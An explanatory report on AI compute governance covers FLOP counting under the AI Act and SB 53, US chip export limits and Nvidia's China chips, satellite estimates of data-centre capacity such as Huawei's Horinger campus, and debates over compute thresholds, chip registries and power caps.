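The AI Act and SB 53 both count a 4-bit floating-point operation the same as a 16-bit one. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". A developer who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic on B200s could therefore cross either law's threshold in the same time with a quarter of the chips, if utilisation didn't change.

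How much weight a law should give operations on shorter numbers depends on its purpose. In Nvidia's 4-bit training experiment, each 4-bit operation contributed about as much to the model's ability as an 8-bit one, so a law aimed at capable models should count it in full. A law aimed at how much hardware someone has should give shorter operations less weight, as American export rules do.

The two laws' definitions fit unusual hardware less well. Read literally, the AI Act doesn't count training in whole-number formats, while SB 53 does. Neither law makes clear how to count operations on an analog chip that multiplies with electric currents.

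### How export rules measure a chip

The United States restricts exports of AI chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and speeds that assume sparsity don't count. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
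|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 × 16 = 15,800 | 1,980 × 8 = 15,800 | – |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 |
| Rubin (training speed) | – | 16,700 × 8 = 133,000 | 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 |

Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the two changes cancel and the H100 and B200 each have the same TPP in every format. Nvidia could not have put either chip over or under the limit just by quoting a different format. TPP rises when designers add silicon, as with the B200's second die, or devote more of the chip to short formats, as with the B300.

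Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Limiting it keeps buyers from getting around the TPP limit by importing many small chips that each stay under it and linking them together. The H100 has a performance density of about 19.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. The A100 scored about 5,000 and had links of exactly 600 GB per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 GB per second to make the A800, then slowed the H100's links to make the H800. Both new chips kept the full 16-bit speed of the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that worked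 around the slower links.

A year later American officials dropped the condition on links and introduced performance density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had 15% of the H100's peak speed. Its TPP was 2,368 and its performance density 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2 at which controls could begin. But Nvidia gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100, 4 trillion bytes per second instead of 3.35 trillion. In the earlier roofline example, an H20 could generate up to 67 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 56 for an H100. The limits had restricted training much more than inference. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume.

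### The American rules at the end of 2026

Since January 2026 the United States has reviewed applications to sell somewhat faster chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this change to Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

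| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Half a B200 (hypothetical) | 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limit on bandwidth matters because TPP doesn't measure memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but an H200 equals about three H100s on Epoch AI's inference index.

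A chip equal to half a B200 would meet both numbers, but Nvidia could not use this policy to sell a new one, because the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published it. That condition prevents a repeat of the H20, which Nvidia designed after seeing the limits.

According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and officials still presume denial for the same chips if they come from another country. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers.

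The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 11% of Rubin's. If the Bureau of Industry and Security leaves the numbers in its rules unchanged, that gap will widen with each generation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said in a statement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

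The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes selling H200s to China, arguing that three million of them would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascend 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026 had about as much computing power as 690,000 H100s, so three million H200s would be a very large addition. But the argument depends on volume, since a few thousand H200s would change little.

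Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first to restrict this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the site provides more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If data centres share work, the limit applies to their combined computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers.

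The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a press estimate that the limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit also equals about 333 B200s or 86 Rubin GPUs. One Vera Rubin rack has 10 million TPP at its training speed and 14 million at its inference speed, so whether a single rack exceeds the limit depends on which speed officials accept.

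At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about six months to perform 10²⁵. The rule therefore prevents frontier training without a licence but still allows fairly large projects. A company could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres, which would suit inference better than training one large model.

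Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled the weights of some advanced models. The government never enforced that earlier rule. The new rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so its numbers could still change.

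If a site draws 2.5 times the power of its chips, 758 H100s need only 1.3 MW, so officials can't expect to detect a violation by satellite. They depend on exporters and data centres to check who owns their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which officials could compare with records from the ownership checks.

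### Estimating a site's capacity from its cooling equipment

Large sites are much easier to find, because their owners have to put cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI uses satellite images to identify the type of equipment and count the units and their fans. It estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the size and number of the fans and the floor area, using relationships fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The site's IT power is then:

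IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by peak PUE gives the power of the whole site.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model. According to a permit, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

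Permits can also include information that images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number and power of their backup generators. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six power estimates based on cooling, chips, company statements and other evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

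Judging by the product specifications, a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but in practice Epoch AI's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model using the same reference values, so the errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger than those comparisons indicate.

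Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external coolers but can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify an international agreement on AI.

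### Huawei's Horinger campus

In November 2026, Epoch AI applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia, China, with three zones of nearly identical buildings (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. In the other two, Cottier and Bye found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

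They judged that three of the four were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have coloured ghost images, which appear when something moves between a satellite's recordings of each colour.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the IT power in use at 170 MW and projects 216 MW once the fourth building opens, around the end of December. Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could use, but the owner may leave racks empty. Reported rack occupancy in the area is about 76%, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW, which probably explains why the projection is 216 MW rather than 286 MW.

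Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two independent checks on the 286 MW figure: a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both are reasonably close.

The number of chips is much less certain. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimate that the three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). On the central estimate, the buildings have one-fourteenth the capacity of Colossus 2, the xAI site in Tennessee that Epoch AI now lists as SpaceX's.

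The main weakness is the conversion from watts to chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. A GB200 rack uses about 0.84 kW, so the same 170 MW could have supported roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had been able to buy Nvidia's chips. An observer who saw only the cooling equipment could not tell which chips were installed.

### How much power does 10²⁶ FLOP need?

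A developer who wanted to cross California's threshold unnoticed could use a surprisingly small site. The table shows what a 100-day run needs at 40% utilisation, if the whole site uses 2.5 times the chips' TDP:

| Chip and number format | Chips needed | Site power |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 93,000 | 93 MW |
| H100, 16-bit | 29,000 | 51 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 13,000 | 33 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 15,000 | 26 MW |
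| B200, 8-bit | 6,400 | 16 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,700 | 10 MW |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 830 | 5 MW |

The last row is optimistic, because 4-bit training rarely achieves the full gain in speed. Even if the site needed twice as much power as that row shows, it would still use about a tenth of the power that the A100s need.

Every site in the table is below 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centres under that size. A developer could reduce the power further by extending the run from 100 days to 270, which would cut the H100 site from 51 to 19 MW and the 16-bit B200 site from 33 to 12 MW. Splitting the B200s for the 100-day run among ten sites would leave about 3 MW at each, as much as one hall of an ordinary data centre, though the developer would need fast links between them.

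Dry coolers also complicate the estimate. They can resemble air-cooled chillers from above, and the heat they remove depends on the temperature of the liquid inside. If the outdoor air is at 25°C, a dry cooler can remove roughly twice as much heat from coolant at 45°C as from coolant at 35°C. An analyst who doesn't know the coolant temperature could therefore misjudge the heat removed by a factor of two, and assumptions about the chips could add more error.

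The largest training runs are still hard to hide, because leading developers have used better chips to train bigger models rather than to build smaller sites. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute of Grok 4, would need about 800 MW for 100 days on B200 chips using 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that the chillers at such sites are also hard to hide. Satellite images are therefore useful for tracking the leading developers but poor at enforcing a fixed threshold that those developers passed long ago. A hundredfold jump in efficiency would make the images useless even for tracking, because the 800 MW run would then need only 8 MW.

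### Making up for weaker chips with more power

A site's power draw can also overstate its computing capacity, because its chips may be inefficient. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, it performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's, but the machine has more than five times as many. It draws about four times as much power and uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

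To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 160 NVL72 racks, drawing 19 MW, or about 96 CloudMatrix machines, drawing 44 MW. At 8 cents per kWh, the extra 25 MW would cost about $5 million over the run. That is cheap for a company with plenty of electricity and no legal access to Nvidia's best chips. The three operating buildings at Horinger could do the same work in about five weeks.

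Extra electricity doesn't help a developer who can't get enough chips. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's production depends heavily on its supply of high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing from each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects this to rise to nine times by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

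Export limits restrict the number and quality of chips a buyer can get, and power consumption shows only part of their effect. The limits also make restricted buyers easier to monitor, because less efficient chips need bigger buildings and more coolers to do the same work.

### Should thresholds go up or down?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds based on training compute are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models now outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, and a model can improve after training by using more compute to answer each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. GPT-5 fits her criticism because it was better than GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute.

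Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter, which regulators can use to choose models to examine before anyone has tested them. In their view, crossing the threshold should trigger tests and reports, and the test results should decide what the developer has to do next. That answers much of Hooker's case against thresholds, but it doesn't address the danger from models below the threshold. The European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but officials have to notice the model first.

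Both laws allow for updates. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and the Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027.

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on what the regulator wants it to cover. A regulator who wants to cover only the largest models would have to raise it about fivefold a year to keep up with frontier training. One who worries about a particular dangerous ability would have to lower it, because the compute needed for the same result falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ under the first policy or fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the second. Faster chips alone don't justify either change, but they make the lower threshold more expensive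 to enforce because more people can afford to cross it.

Hooker suggests setting thresholds relative to other recent models. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But if frontier training grows fivefold a year, a model as large as today's leader would escape the rule after about 17 months, though it would be no less capable. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

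SB 53's revenue test also limits the burden. As 10²⁶ FLOP gets cheaper, small developers will cross the threshold without taking on the law's heaviest duties. This protects start-ups and university groups, but a small company with a dangerous model will have fewer duties than a large company with the same model.

### Registries and caps

Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry that would track advanced chips from the factory onwards. A registry can keep up with better hardware because officials would know which chips each owner has without inferring them from megawatts. Its main difficulty is the chips already sold, many of them in places that outsiders can't identify. The researchers also warn that such powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control over AI, and recommend exempting small amounts of computing and reviewing the rules regularly.

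Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superhuman AI development, proposed much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Two Rubin GPUs would exceed that limit, yet they and their share of the site's other equipment need only about 11 kW, roughly what a home electric car charger supplies. That is too little power and heat to detect, so enforcement would depend on chip records, inspections and informants.

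The draft treaty states its limit in H100-equivalents, which adjust for faster chips, unlike a limit on the number of chips. The unit still has to measure the relevant properties of a chip, and 8-bit speed, like total processing performance (TPP), does not include memory.

A treaty could instead cap the power draw of AI data centres, which inspectors can check at the grid connection without seeing anyone's code. But if efficiency rises 40% a year, a fixed power cap would let computing capacity double about every two years. To hold capacity constant, negotiators would have to lower the cap by 29% every year. Equal caps would also favour whichever country had the better chips. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, so a Chinese site with the same power draw would have 40% of the computing capacity. China would have little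 reason to accept equal caps unless it could buy or build better chips.

A cap on training runs alone would let chips accumulate and create a hardware overhang. A cap on the number of chips would avoid most of the overhang, but governments would have to agree on it while the companies that make and buy chips are still expanding as fast as their suppliers allow.
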